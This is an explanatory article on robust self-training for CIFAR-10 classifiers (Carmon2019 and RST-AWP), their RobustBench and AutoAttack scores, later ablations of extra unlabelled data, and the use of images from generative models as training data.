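# Carmon et al.'s robust self-training models on RobustBench and the research on extra training data that followed

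## What are the Carmon2019 and RST-AWP models, and how were they trained?

Carmon2019 and RST-AWP are image classifiers, from 2019 and 2020, trained to stay accurate when someone tampers with the picture. CIFAR-10 is a dataset of small colour images in ten classes, with 50,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. Both models were trained on its training images and on 500,000 further images that no person had sorted into those classes. RobustBench, a public leaderboard for such classifiers, lists them as Carmon2019Unlabeled and Wu2020Adversarial_extra.

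The Carmon2019 model comes from *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2019), by Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues. RST-AWP comes from *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* (2020), by Wu, Xia and Wang, who added adversarial weight perturbation to Carmon et al.'s training method.

### Adversarial examples and training against them

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a classifier gets it wrong. The changed image should look the same to a person, but nobody has a good working definition of "looks the same", as Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019) point out in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*. Researchers therefore usually set a numerical limit on the change. The set of changes an attacker may make is called the threat model. Here, unless stated otherwise, the attacker may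 change each pixel value by at most 8/255 of its full range. This is a limit on the ℓ∞ norm of the change, which is the largest change to any single value.

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that the model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under attack. It depends on the attack used, because a weak attack misses adversarial examples that a stronger one would find, so a high score may only mean that the attack was weak.

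The standard defence is adversarial training, which means training on adversarial examples computed afresh at each step. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as one optimization inside another:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \Big]$$

Here θ stands for the network's weights, x for an image, y for its label, L for the loss and S for the threat model. The inner part is the attack, which finds the permitted change δ that raises the loss most. Mądry and colleagues did this by projected gradient descent, which nudges every pixel in the direction that raises the loss, pulls back any pixel that has passed the limit, and repeats. The outer part is ordinary training on the resulting images. Their CIFAR-10 network reached 46% robust accuracy.

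TRADES, the method of Zhang and colleagues, starts from a split of the robust error into two parts. Some images the classifier gets wrong anyway. Others it gets right, but they lie so close to the boundary between two classes that a permitted change pushes them across. TRADES gives each part its own term in the loss. In the form that Carmon's group used, it reads:

$$L_{\text{robust}}(\theta,x,y) = -\log p_\theta(y \mid x) \;+\; \beta \max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty \le \epsilon} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\big\|\,p_\theta(\cdot \mid x')\big)$$

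The first term is the usual penalty for a wrong answer. The second term grows with the difference between the class probabilities for the clean image x and those for the worst nearby image x′, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence (D_KL). The constant β sets the weight of stability relative to correctness, and Carmon et al. set it to 6. The second term does not use the label y, so unlabelled images can also help train the model to make stable predictions.

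### Why more data might help, and why it might not need labels

In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt et al. (2018) adversarially trained a network on CIFAR-10. It fitted the training set almost perfectly even under attack, but classified only 47% of attacked test images correctly. Its accuracy on clean test images was about 87%, so it had learned to classify new images, but not robustly. Schmidt et al. suspected that 50,000 training images were too few.

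They made the suspicion precise with a toy problem. Each data point has d coordinates and belongs to one of two classes, labelled +1 and −1. Points in the first class scatter around a vector μ and points in the second around −μ, with the same Gaussian noise in every coordinate. A learner has to estimate the direction of μ from samples. At a suitable noise level, one labelled sample is enough for 99% clean accuracy. But if an attacker can change each coordinate by up to a fixed ε, the number of samples needed for robust accuracy grows roughly as √d, and they proved this for every possible learning algorithm. Shifts of ε across d coordinates add up, so the attack succeeds unless the learned direction is close to the true one. Sampling noise makes the learned direction less accurate, and only more samples average that noise out.

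Carmon and colleagues (Ludwig Schmidt is among them) asked which part of those extra samples does the work, the points or their labels. They scaled the problem so that $n_0$ labelled examples suffice for a passable clean classifier. A robust one then needs more examples by a factor of about

$$\epsilon^2 \sqrt{d/n_0}$$

leaving out constants and a logarithm. Take ε = 0.3 and $d/n_0$ = 10,000. Then ε² is 0.09, the square root is 100, and the factor is 9. If 1,000 labelled examples are enough for clean accuracy, robustness takes something like 9,000. Their theorem is that the additional examples need no labels: $n_0$ labelled points, plus unlabelled points in the larger number, bring the expected robust error down to one in a thousand or less.

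The proof uses a simple procedure that trains a classifier on the labelled points, uses it to predict labels for the rest, and averages the points with predicted labels to get a new estimate of μ. The first classifier makes many mistakes but is right more often than wrong, so the average contains a positive multiple of μ (at least a sixth of it, with high probability), and the noise shrinks as points are added. Wrong predictions shorten the estimated vector, but this does no harm because only the direction matters for a linear classifier.

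The bound for unlabelled data has a constant of 288, compared with 4 in the fully labelled version. The theorem describes how the need for data grows, and isn't a guide to how many photographs to collect. A DeepMind group proved much the same result at the same time. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues, 2019) showed that one labelled example is enough in Schmidt's original version of the problem if there are enough unlabelled ones.

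### Robust self-training, step by step

Carmon's group called the practical version robust self-training, or RST. It needs images that resemble those in CIFAR-10, and 80 Million Tiny Images was an obvious source because CIFAR-10 is a hand-labelled subset of it. Its makers gathered 79,302,017 pictures by entering keywords into image search engines and shrinking the results to 32 by 32 pixels. Most of the pictures show nothing from CIFAR-10's ten classes, and the keywords don't reliably describe what the pictures show.

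To select the extra images, Carmon et al. trained an 11-way classifier, with ten outputs for the CIFAR-10 classes and an eleventh for "none of these". It learned the eleventh class from a million random Tiny Images whose keywords do not occur in CIFAR-10. The classifier distinguished CIFAR-10 images from other Tiny Images with 93.8% accuracy. Before using it, the group removed every image whose pixels closely matched those of a CIFAR-10 test image, since near-copies of test images in the training data would have inflated the scores. This left 65,807,640 candidates. For each of the ten classes, they kept the 50,000 images that the classifier assigned to that class with the highest confidence.

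The resulting 500K set is noisy. Many images labelled "frog" or "deer" show neither animal, and Carmon et al. estimated that 90% to 95% of the images were relevant. They could have tuned the selector further but chose not to, partly because real unlabelled data would be noisy too.

A separate network then classified the unlabelled images in the 500K set, and its predictions served as their labels, known as pseudo-labels. This network was trained in the ordinary, non-robust way on CIFAR-10 alone and had 96.0% clean accuracy. An attacker could fool it easily, but that does not matter at this stage because it only has to label the 500K set, which nobody is attacking.

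In the last step, Carmon et al. trained a new network with the TRADES loss on all 550,000 images. Like the selector and the pseudo-labeller, it was a WRN-28-10, a Wide ResNet 28 layers deep and 10 times the base width. Every batch held 128 original and 128 pseudo-labelled images, so each extra image counted a tenth as much as an original one. Training ran for 39,000 steps, or about 100 passes through CIFAR-10 and 10 through the 500K set. It took 28 hours on four graphics cards, and the group expected longer training to help a little.

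### What the extra images gained

The model had 62.5% robust accuracy under the strongest attacks Carmon and colleagues tried, compared with 55.4% for the published TRADES model. Its clean accuracy was also higher, at 89.7% compared with 84.9%, which is unusual because making a model more robust normally lowers its clean accuracy.

There is good evidence that the extra data caused the seven-point gain. The TRADES model was, if anything, the larger network (34 layers against 28). When Carmon et al. retrained TRADES on their own architecture without extra images, robust accuracy on test images peaked and then fell as training continued, a pattern now called robust overfitting. Stopping at the peak gave 54.1%. Robust accuracy did not fall this way when they trained with the 500K set. Data augmentation, which masks or distorts the labelled images to add variety, did not substitute for new images,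 as two popular schemes reached 51.2% and 47.4%. The extra images alone do not make a model robust either. An ordinary classifier trained on the same 550,000 images scored 96.4% on clean test images and 0% under attack.

In these experiments, the extra images did not need human labels, but they did need reasonably accurate pseudo-labels to improve robustness much. Carmon et al. also trained a model that used the 500K set only in the second TRADES term, which does not use labels. It reached 56.5% robust accuracy, barely above TRADES. Giving each image a fixed pseudo-label added another six points.

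How decent? A second dataset, SVHN, gives a direct measurement. It contains photographs of house numbers, with 73,000 core training images and 531,000 extra ones that do have labels, so one can hide the labels and see what that costs. With each pixel value free to move by 4/255, robust accuracy was:

| Training images | Robust accuracy | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 73,000 labelled | 75.3% | 94.7% |
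| 73,000 labelled and 531,000 pseudo-labelled | 86.0% | 97.1% |
| 604,000 labelled | 86.4% | 97.5% |

Nearly the whole gain came from the images. SVHN flatters the method somewhat, since the extra images are easy and the pseudo-labeller got only 1.6% of them wrong. But on CIFAR-10, too, the group could discard most of the human labels: with 8,000 of the 50,000, plus the unlabelled images, the model still beat TRADES trained on all of them. (The selector that built the 500K set had seen every label, so this is not quite a test of life with 8,000.)

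When Uesato and colleagues deliberately made half the labels wrong, their models lost less than ten points of robust accuracy. They explained this by dividing robust error into misclassification and instability, as TRADES does. Robust models fail on test images mostly because their predictions are unstable, and training on a mislabelled image can still make predictions stable around that image.

Adding more images brought diminishing returns. Training on 100,000 images from the 500K set gave Carmon's model about half the gain of the full set. The trend was uneven, though, and with 40,000 images the model did worse than TRADES, probably because the group had not retuned the training for the smaller set. They thought the benefit levelled off at around 500,000 images for their network and computing budget, and expected that point to rise as both grew.

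Unlabelled data helped even when much of it was irrelevant to the task, though more relevant data helped more. In the toy problem, if only a fraction α of the unlabelled points is relevant, the total number required grows as 1/α², so four times as many points are needed when half are relevant. For real images, Carmon et al. replaced part of the 500K set with random Tiny Images and trained a smaller network on the mixture. There were still gains when half the images were irrelevant, and at 80% relevance the result was close to that of the full set. Completely irrelevant images brought almost no gain but did no harm.

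Uesato and colleagues' results appear more sensitive to off-topic images. Their method is nearly the same as RST, with a somewhat different loss, and they also took extra images from Tiny Images. Against a strong attack they chose, a 34-layer network reached 52.6% accuracy with 100,000 extra images and 53.4% with 200,000. With 500,000, it dropped to 49.0%, and clean accuracy fell to 78.3%. They attributed the decline to the many off-topic images in the larger set. Their best model, which had 106 layers and used 200,000 extra images, scored 56.3%.

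Differences in image selection are a plausible reason why 500,000 images worked for Carmon's group but not for Uesato's, though neither group tested this. Uesato's group filtered images by keyword, then ranked them by the confidence of a classifier that had only the ten CIFAR-10 classes and so could not mark an image as belonging to none of them. Carmon's selector had an eleventh class for such images. The groups also used different losses, batch sizes and networks, so the cause remains uncertain. Under an attack that both groups used, their best models scored within about a point of each other.

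All of these figures come from attacks that people have tried. Carmon et al. also trained models with a mathematical guarantee, using randomized smoothing, which takes a vote over many noisy copies of an image. The 500K set also helped these models, raising the share of test images with a guaranteed correct answer, for changes of up to 2/255, from 58.6% to 63.8%.

### Adversarial weight perturbation and RST-AWP

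Wu, Xia and Wang took a different approach to overfitting. They trained a small network adversarially for 200 epochs (passes through the training set) and found that its robust accuracy was 84% on training images but 43% on test images. They then measured how the loss under attack changed when they shifted the network's weights in random directions. Early in training, when the gap between the two accuracies was small, these shifts hardly changed the loss, but as the gap grew, even small shifts raised it steeply. In their terms, the weight loss landscape had gone from flat to sharp, and a flat landscape tends to go with a small gap.

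Their remedy is to train for flatness directly. Adversarial weight perturbation, or AWP, attacks the weights as well as the images:

$$\min_{w} \; \max_{v \in V} \; \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \; \max_{\|x_i' - x_i\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \ell\big(f_{w+v}(x_i'),\, y_i\big)$$

The network f has weights w, and v is a small shift in those weights chosen to make the loss as large as possible. Each image gets its own worst-case change, but the whole batch shares the same v.

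The size of v needs a limit, and a single number for the whole network would not do. Weights in different layers have different scales, and in many networks one can multiply one layer by 10, divide the next by 10 and have the same function as before. The limit is therefore relative, layer by layer:

$$\|v_l\| \le \gamma \, \|w_l\|$$

In the main experiments γ was 0.005, so the shift in a layer could be at most half a percent of the size of that layer's weights. Such a small shift is effective because of its direction. Random shifts flattened the loss landscape only at about a hundred times that size, and by then they were disrupting training.

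A training step begins with the usual attack on the images. The algorithm then moves v one step in the direction that raises the batch's loss most, and trims it layer by layer to the limit. It computes the gradient at the shifted weights w + v, takes an ordinary step downhill from there, and subtracts v again:

$$w \leftarrow (w+v) - \eta \, \nabla_{w+v} \, \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \ell\big(f_{w+v}(x_i'), y_i\big) - v$$

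with m the batch size and η the learning rate. The subtraction matters because v is only a probe. Without it the weights would drift in the direction of higher loss. All this adds about 8% to the training time. RST-AWP is this procedure with the TRADES loss, applied to CIFAR-10 together with the pseudo-labelled images.

On its own ground AWP works well. Plain adversarial training of the small network ended at 44.4% robust accuracy, after a peak of 52.8%. With AWP the peak was 55.4% and the end 54.7%, so most of the late decline had gone. For larger networks Wu, Xia and Wang measured robust accuracy with AutoAttack, a fixed sequence of four attacks:

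| Method | Robust, without AWP | Robust, with AWP | Clean, without AWP | Clean, with AWP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 52.60% | 54.04% | 86.07% | 85.57% |
| TRADES | 53.08% | 56.17% | 84.65% | 85.36% |
| RST | 59.53% | 60.05% | 89.69% | 88.25% |

AWP raises TRADES's accuracy under attack by three points and also improves its accuracy on clean images. It raises RST's accuracy under attack by only half a point and lowers its clean accuracy by almost one and a half. On a test set of 10,000 images, RST-AWP gets 52 more right than RST under attack and 144 fewer right without one. Wu, Xia and Wang give the spread between repeated runs only as less than 0.40 points, so the gain under attack is not far above the noise and doesn't show that RST-AWP is a clear improvement on Carmon2019.

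Wu, Xia and Wang also found that RST already flattens the weight loss landscape, although its loss has no term aimed at this. A reasonable inference, which they did not test, is that AWP adds little to RST because the extra images already have much of the same effect. This is consistent with Carmon's group seeing no robust overfitting once they added the 500K set. But TRADES also gives a flatter landscape than plain adversarial training, and in the table it gained more from AWP than RST did, so prior flatness cannot be the whole explanation. The networks also differ, with 34 layers in the first two rows and 28 in the third.

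## How did these models become baselines on RobustBench, and how much did the extra images contribute?

Until 2020, research groups mostly tested their classifiers with attacks of their own choosing, so nobody could safely compare scores from different papers. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) complained in *RobustBench* that, despite more than 3,000 papers on adversarial examples, it was often unclear which defences worked. They set up a public leaderboard that applies the same test to every classifier, and a "Model Zoo" from which anyone can download most of the listed classifiers with two lines of code.

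### One test for everybody

Most attacks follow the gradient, which measures how the loss responds to a small change in each pixel. A defence can spoil the gradient without making the classifier much harder to fool, and many published defences did little else. RobustBench therefore excludes models whose gradient is zero almost everywhere (for example, because they round pixels to a few coarse levels), models that use randomness when they classify, and models that solve a new optimization problem for each image. But randomness can improve robustness, and the rules also exclude Carmon et al.'s own certified models, which vote over noisy copies of an image. Croce and colleagues accept that the leaderboard may be biased as a result, and say they will lift the restrictions if a reliable standard test for such models appears.

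The test is AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*, built from four attacks with all settings fixed in advance. Two of them are versions of projected gradient descent that adjust their own step size. One of these raises the usual cross-entropy loss. The other raises this quantity:

$$\frac{z_t - z_y}{z_{(1)} - \tfrac{1}{2}\big(z_{(3)} + z_{(4)}\big)}$$

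Here z is the network's score for each class, y is the right class, t is a wrong class that the attacker is aiming for, and $z_{(1)}$, $z_{(3)}$ and $z_{(4)}$ are the highest, third-highest and fourth-highest scores. The value turns positive once the wrong class scores higher than the right one. Because of the division, multiplying every score by 100 doesn't change it, so inflated scores give a network no protection. One model in Croce and Hein's tests had 89.48% accuracy under the cross-entropy attack but 0.00% under this one, which tries nine wrong classes in turn.

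The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest change that produces a mistake. The fourth, Square Attack, ignores gradients and searches at random, with 5,000 tries per image, so it can find mistakes in models whose gradients mislead the other three. An image counts as correctly classified only if all four attacks fail on it. A better attack could still lower the resulting accuracy, and RobustBench also lists any lower figure that someone finds.

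### What the common test did to the published scores

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 models without random components. It gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported for all but one of them, and by more than ten points for 13. Two CIFAR-10 models with published scores of 68.7% and 66.9%, both above Carmon2019's 62.5%, fell to 36.45% and 26.93%. Carmon2019 fell only three points, to 59.53%, the best result of the 25 CIFAR-10 models they tested at 8/255. The targeted attack alone reduced its accuracy to 59.54%, and the other three attacks together made it misclassify only one more image out of 10,000.

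TRADES had a robust accuracy of 53.08% under AutoAttack, compared with 55.4% in Carmon et al.'s measurements and 56.43% in the TRADES paper. Croce and Hein tested it at the TRADES paper's perturbation limit of 0.031, slightly below 8/255. Carmon2019's lead over TRADES shrank only slightly, from 7.1 points in Carmon et al.'s measurements to 6.45 points under AutoAttack. Network size cannot explain the lead, since TRADES has the larger network.

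The next two models in the table were also trained on extra images. Uesato's model scored 56.03%, and one that Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika had trained with labelled photographs from ImageNet scored 54.92%. The best model trained without extra images reached 53.42%. Carmon's model also did better than Uesato's under AutoAttack, although the two had looked about equally good under an attack that both groups used. Uesato's model was ahead by 62.03% to 60.64% when Croce and Hein's second attack aimed at no particular class. When the attack aimed at particular wrong classes, Carmon's model led by 59.54% to 56.27%.

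Carmon2019's score has hardly changed since. *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (Gowal, Qin and colleagues, 2020) combined parts of AutoAttack with another strong attack and got 59.47%, a difference of six images. More recent evidence is indirect. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) compared AutoAttack with the best result from a large pool of attacks, image by image and over a range of limits. On the paper's 20 CIFAR-10 models, AutoAttack achieved between 98.6% and 99.9% of the whole pool's result under the ℓ∞ norm. Neither Carmon2019 nor RST-AWP was among the 20, but there is no obvious reason to expect them to be exceptions.

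### The checkpoint and the image set in later work

Carmon2019 became a reference point partly because it was easy to get. It is the example in the tutorial that Croce and colleagues publish with the RobustBench software. The reader loads the model and 50 test images, then measures 58% robust accuracy under an ordinary gradient attack and 52% under two of AutoAttack's four attacks. The difference is only three images, but it illustrates how weak attacks can overstate robustness. The tutorial also tests the model on images with artificial fog. Carmon2019 classifies 31.1% of them correctly, compared with 74.4% for an ordinary, non-robust classifier, so training against tiny worst-case changes did not protect it against fog.

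Croce and colleagues also wanted designers of new attacks to test them on more models. Researchers customarily tried every new attack on the networks from Mądry's group and TRADES, and some attacks may have been overfitted to those two. *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (Pintor, Brendel and colleagues, 2021), for example, used three CIFAR-10 models, including Carmon2019 from RobustBench, to test an attack that searches for the smallest change that makes a model misclassify an image. Carmon2019 was then in the leaderboard's top five.

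The 500K set was used more widely than the model. According to Croce and colleagues, leaderboard entries that use extra data often use this set. They mark entries that use extra data because it gives "a clear advantage" in both clean and robust accuracy.

On 29 June 2020, the makers of 80 Million Tiny Images, the source of the extra images, announced in a letter that they were taking the dataset offline, as reported in Fox News' *MIT pulls massive AI dataset over racist, misogynistic content* (2020). They had built its list of categories automatically from the nouns in WordNet, a lexical database, and the list included slurs. The Next Web (2020) quoted their explanation that the dataset was too large, and its pictures too small, for people to inspect by eye. They asked researchers to stop using the dataset and delete their copies.

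The 500K set remained available after its source was withdrawn because Carmon's group distributed it separately, and Gowal and colleagues were still pointing readers to it that October. Taken literally, the request to delete copies also covers the 500K set and CIFAR-10, since both were drawn from the collection, though everybody in the field still uses CIFAR-10. After the withdrawal, only researchers who already had a copy of the full collection could select a larger or better set from it.

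Both models have since slipped to the middle of the leaderboard. In the CIFAR-10 table included with the RobustBench software, as of May 2026, RST-AWP ranks 32nd of 75 robust models with 60.04% robust accuracy, and Carmon2019 ranks 35th with 59.53%. A far larger network, a WRN-94-16, ranks first with 73.71%. Many of the other models ranked above the two are also larger. Among plain WRN-28-10 networks, RST-AWP ranks 9th and Carmon2019 12th. A WRN-70-16 that Gowal's group trained on CIFAR-10 alone ranks 47th with 57.14%, even though it has 267 million weights, compared with 36 million in a WRN-28-10.

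### Separating the images from everything else

That last comparison suggests that the extra images helped more than a sevenfold increase in network size, but leaderboard entries differ in several ways at once. Gowal's group at DeepMind trained more than 150 robust models to test one change at a time. They started with a WRN-28-10 and plain adversarial training. Over ten runs, its robust accuracy averaged 50.80% when trained on CIFAR-10 alone and 58.41% with the 500K set added, with a spread of about a quarter of a point in each case. Clean accuracy rose from 84.85% to 90.93%.

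The runs with extra images used batches of 1,024 and the equivalent of 400 passes through CIFAR-10, while the runs without them used batches of 128 and 200 passes. Gowal and colleagues also varied these settings. The extra images added between 5.9 and 7.8 points at equal batch sizes, and 6.6 points when both kinds of run used 200 passes. The images therefore account for most of the difference in either comparison.

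They also repeated the comparison with other ingredients changed. All figures are robust accuracy:

| Set-up | CIFAR-10 alone | With extra images | Gain from images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training, WRN-28-10 | 50.80% | 58.41% | 7.6 |
| TRADES loss | 51.91% | 59.45% | 7.5 |
| Weight averaging | 52.10% | 59.14% | 7.0 |
| SiLU activations | 51.40% | 59.54% | 8.1 |
| Larger network, WRN-46-20 | 53.24% | 61.14% | 7.9 |
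| TRADES, averaging and SiLU, WRN-70-16 | 57.20% | 65.88% | 8.7 |

The second row nearly replicates Carmon2019, using the same loss, network size and images, and it scores within a tenth of a point of the original. It also shows that replacing plain adversarial training with TRADES adds about one point, and the images add seven and a half.

Weight averaging means keeping a running average of the network's weights during training and using the average at test time:

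$$\theta' \leftarrow \tau\,\theta' + (1-\tau)\,\theta$$

with τ = 0.995 in the table. The averaged network reaches a higher robust accuracy and stays near its peak for about 25 passes, so it matters less exactly when one stops training. The benefit is 1.3 points without extra images and 0.7 with them. Adversarial weight perturbation shows the same pattern, and Gowal and colleagues suspect that the two techniques do much the same thing.

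SiLU is a smooth replacement for ReLU, a function that sets negative numbers to zero and that most networks apply to each intermediate value. SiLU helped more with the extra images than without them. Smoothness alone does not seem to explain the benefit, because two other smooth functions, ELU and softplus, did worse than ReLU.

Results improved steadily with network size. Gowal and colleagues trained twelve sizes, from WRN-28-10 to WRN-46-20, and the 500K set added 7.3 to 8.5 points at every size. For the same training time, adding depth helped more than adding width. A WRN-46-15 beat a WRN-28-20 by about one point without extra images and by two thirds of a point with them.

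The bottom row of the table combines the improvements. The final model reaches 65.88%, 15 points above the plain baseline's 50.80%. The extra images add 7.6 points if they are added first and 8.7 if they are added last, so they account for half of the gain or slightly more. The better training recipe and the larger network account for the rest. A WRN-28-10 with the new recipe and extra images reached 62.80%, 3.3 points above Carmon2019 at the same size, and the larger network added another 3.1. Extra images also helped on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with a hundred classes, where they raised the final model's robust accuracy from 30.03% to 36.88%.

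Longer training helped, as Carmon's group had expected, but only up to a point, because the extra images delayed overfitting but didn't prevent it. With the 500K set, plain adversarial training reached 53.20% after 100 passes, 57.37% after 200 and 58.41% after 400, but only 56.98% after 800.

### Choosing and weighting the photographs

Gowal's group also went back to Tiny Images and repeated Carmon et al.'s selection, with a different classifier to score the pictures. They made sets of three sizes, each containing the smaller ones, and trained the baseline network on each:

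| Extra images | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original 500K set | 58.41% |
| Re-selected, 200,000 | 57.29% |
| Re-selected, 500,000 | 59.12% |
| Re-selected, 1,000,000 | 58.89% |

Choosing a new set of 500,000 images gained 0.7 points, but doubling the number to a million gained nothing more. Gowal and colleagues attribute this to how the sets are built. Selection starts with the images the classifier is most sure about and works down, so an image added later with the label "frog" is less likely to show a frog, or anything else from the ten classes. The rule also requires the same number of images for every class, so a set of a million must include 100,000 images labelled "frog" even if the good ones have run out.

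The explanation is reasonable, but this experiment is weak evidence for it. The drop from 500,000 to a million images is 0.23 points, no more than the usual spread between runs. The mixture of images in training also matters. These runs kept Carmon et al.'s half-and-half batches, so each extra image in the million-image set had half the weight of one in the 500,000-image set.

Gowal and colleagues tried other ratios on the original 500K set. Robust accuracy rose from 51.79%, when nine tenths of each batch came from CIFAR-10, to a peak of 59.36% at three parts CIFAR-10 to seven parts extra images. At that ratio an extra photograph has nearly a quarter of the weight of an original. Accuracy was still 58.06% at one to nine, where the weights are almost equal, so the noisy photographs were better training material than Carmon et al.'s cautious weighting implied. Changing the ratio to three to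 seven helped the million-image set more than the 500K set, by 1.32 points against 0.95, and took it to about 60.2%. This suggests that the second half-million images added little and that part of their apparent harm came from the ratio, so the table isn't good evidence that a million images are too many.

### How fair is the leaderboard?

Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*, argue that entries on public leaderboards, including RobustBench, differ so much in architecture, length and style of training, and data that a reader cannot tell whether a higher rank reflects a better method or better conditions. In their benchmark of low-compute training methods, they fix the network for each dataset, fix the training schedule and ban all outside data.

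RobustBench's labels partly address the criticism. Every entry lists its architecture, so readers can compare models of the same size. RST-AWP and Carmon2019 share an architecture and a set of extra images, so the half-point difference between them is as fair a comparison as the leaderboard offers. The label for extra data is cruder, since it shows only whether a model used any, not how many images or how well they were chosen. Croce and colleagues gave a "no" to a model trained on additional synthetic images, which they mention only in a footnote. The table in the software package omits this label.

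The leaderboard has no column for training budget, yet in Gowal's results, going from 100 passes to 400 added five points with the network, method and images held fixed. The choice of 8/255 as the size of the permitted change also matters. When Scionis and colleagues varied that size, nearly every model in their AutoAttack rankings changed places, though the big shifts they report on CIFAR-10 were under a different norm. A rank of 32nd or 35th is therefore a weak basis for judging a training method.

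## Can generated images replace photographs?

After 80 Million Tiny Images was withdrawn, researchers had no ready source of new photographs for CIFAR-10. Generative models offered an alternative, since they learn from a set of images and can then produce any number of similar ones.

A diffusion model is a generative model that learns to remove noise. Its training material is real images with random noise added in varying amounts, and it learns to predict the clean versions. To make a new image, it starts from pure noise and removes a little at each step until a picture remains. The usual score for the results is the Fréchet Inception distance, or FID. It passes real and generated images through Inception, a standard image network, and compares the network's internal features for the two sets:

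$$\mathrm{FID} = \|\mu_r-\mu_g\|^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\big(\Sigma_r+\Sigma_g-2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\big)$$

Here μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of the features, for real (r) and generated (g) images. A lower FID is better, but a generator that merely copied its training images would get a nearly perfect one.

Adding generated images to CIFAR-10 makes a classifier much more robust, even when the generator was trained only on CIFAR-10. This is puzzling because the generator was trained on the same 50,000 images as the classifier, so its samples can't contain information about frogs or trucks that those images lack. Many researchers also thought that generators produced too narrow a range of images to be good training material.

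### CutMix and the first million images

*Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues, 2021) starts with the problem of robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy falls on test images while it keeps rising on training images. In the paper's runs on CIFAR-10 alone, this began soon after the learning rate dropped, two thirds of the way through training.

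Overfitting also makes weight averaging, which keeps a running average of a network's weights during training, less effective. Rebuffi's group compared the average to a vote among recent versions of the network, which works best when all of them are good. Once overfitting begins, each new version makes the average worse. Any technique that prevents this decline should therefore make averaging more useful, even if it doesn't improve the network's peak performance.

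CutMix, which replaces part of one image with a piece of another, prevents overfitting. Without weight averaging, the best robust accuracy with CutMix is about the same as with random cropping, which is why earlier groups saw no benefit in such schemes. But accuracy doesn't decline after its peak, so the weight-averaged network keeps improving until training ends. Over ten runs each, the mean robust accuracy of a WRN-28-10 was 54.44% with cropping and 57.50% with CutMix. Cutout, which blanks out a patch, doesn't prevent overfitting, and weight averaging added 2.05 points to its accuracy, compared with 3.14 for CutMix.

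CutMix still produces variations on the training images. The group took 10,000 CutMix images and found the nearest neighbour of each among training images, test images and the other CutMix images. The nearest neighbour was a training image for 84% of them and a test image for only 4%. Photographs from the 500K set were about equally likely to be closest to a training image (30%) or a test image (29%). Images from DDPM, a 2020 diffusion model, were also about equally likely to be closest to either (22% and 20%).

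The group then repeated Carmon et al.'s procedure with DDPM in place of Tiny Images. They generated five million images, labelled them with an ordinary classifier and kept the 100,000 most confidently labelled in each class. The results, under AutoAttack and one further attack, were:

| Network and augmentation | No extra images | 1M generated | 500K photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-28-10, cropping | 54.44% | 60.73% | 63.05% |
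| WRN-28-10, CutMix | 57.50% | 60.73% | 62.06% |
| WRN-70-16, cropping | 57.17% | 63.58% | 65.88% |
| WRN-70-16, CutMix | 60.07% | 64.20% | 66.56% |

With cropping, the generated images gave about three quarters of the gain that the photographs did. Some of that gain comes from the longer training and larger batches used in the runs with extra images. The last two columns share a recipe, and the photographs do better in all four rows, by 2.3 points or more in three of them, although there were only half as many photographs as generated images. CutMix adds little once a network has extra images, and with photographs it makes the small network worse. Rebuffi's group suspected that a WRN-28-10 is too small to make use of both.

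### What a generator has to get right

The group later split this work into two papers, one on augmentation (*Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness*, by Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues, 2021) and one on generators. In the second, Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues (2021), *Improving Robustness using Generated Data*, they trained a WRN-28-10 with a million images from each of five sources:

| Source of images | FID | Robust accuracy |
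|---|---|---|
| None | – | 54.44% |
| Gaussian noise fitted to each class | 117.62 | 55.37% |
| VDVAE, a variational autoencoder | 26.44 | 55.51% |
| BigGAN, a generative adversarial network | 13.78 | 55.99% |
| StyleGAN2, a generative adversarial network | 2.57 | 58.17% |
| DDPM, a diffusion model | 3.15 | 60.73% |

StyleGAN2 has a better FID than DDPM, but its images helped much less. Gowal et al. suggest that StyleGAN2 slightly memorized its training images, because 28.1% of the images it generated were closest to a training image and 27.2% to a test image, compared with 29.3% and 29.2% for DDPM. That is a small difference to explain a gap of two and a half points, and they warn that such distance measurements are inaccurate.

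A network trained only on DDPM images reached 58.43% robust accuracy on the real test set, four points more than one trained on the original photographs. A network trained only on BigGAN images reached 43.34%, which was 52 points below its robust accuracy on new BigGAN images. BigGAN's images are easy and too much alike, and most of the robustness the network learned from them did not carry over to photographs.

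To make the Gaussian images, the group reduced each of a class's 5,000 training images to 200 coordinates, computed the mean and covariance, and drew random points from the matching Gaussian. The resulting images are coloured blurs, but they still raised robust accuracy by 0.93 points when they made up a fifth of each batch, and they helped at any share from a tenth to a half. The gain is small, and results varied by 0.39 points between runs, but luck is a less likely explanation because the images helped at several mixing ratios.

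Gowal and colleagues offer an explanation for an idealized network of unlimited capacity. Generated images are then as good as real ones under three conditions:

- The classifier that supplies the pseudo-labels is right about every realistic image.
- The generator has some chance of producing anything in the range of realistic images.
- It never produces an image that lies within the attacker's reach of a realistic one but gets a different label.

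A network with unlimited capacity can learn to resist attacks on every image the generator produces, including the realistic, correctly labelled ones. Unrealistic images do no harm because the network has room to fit them too. Real networks have limited capacity and waste some of it on unrealistic images, so for them the generator's output should match the real distribution as closely as possible.

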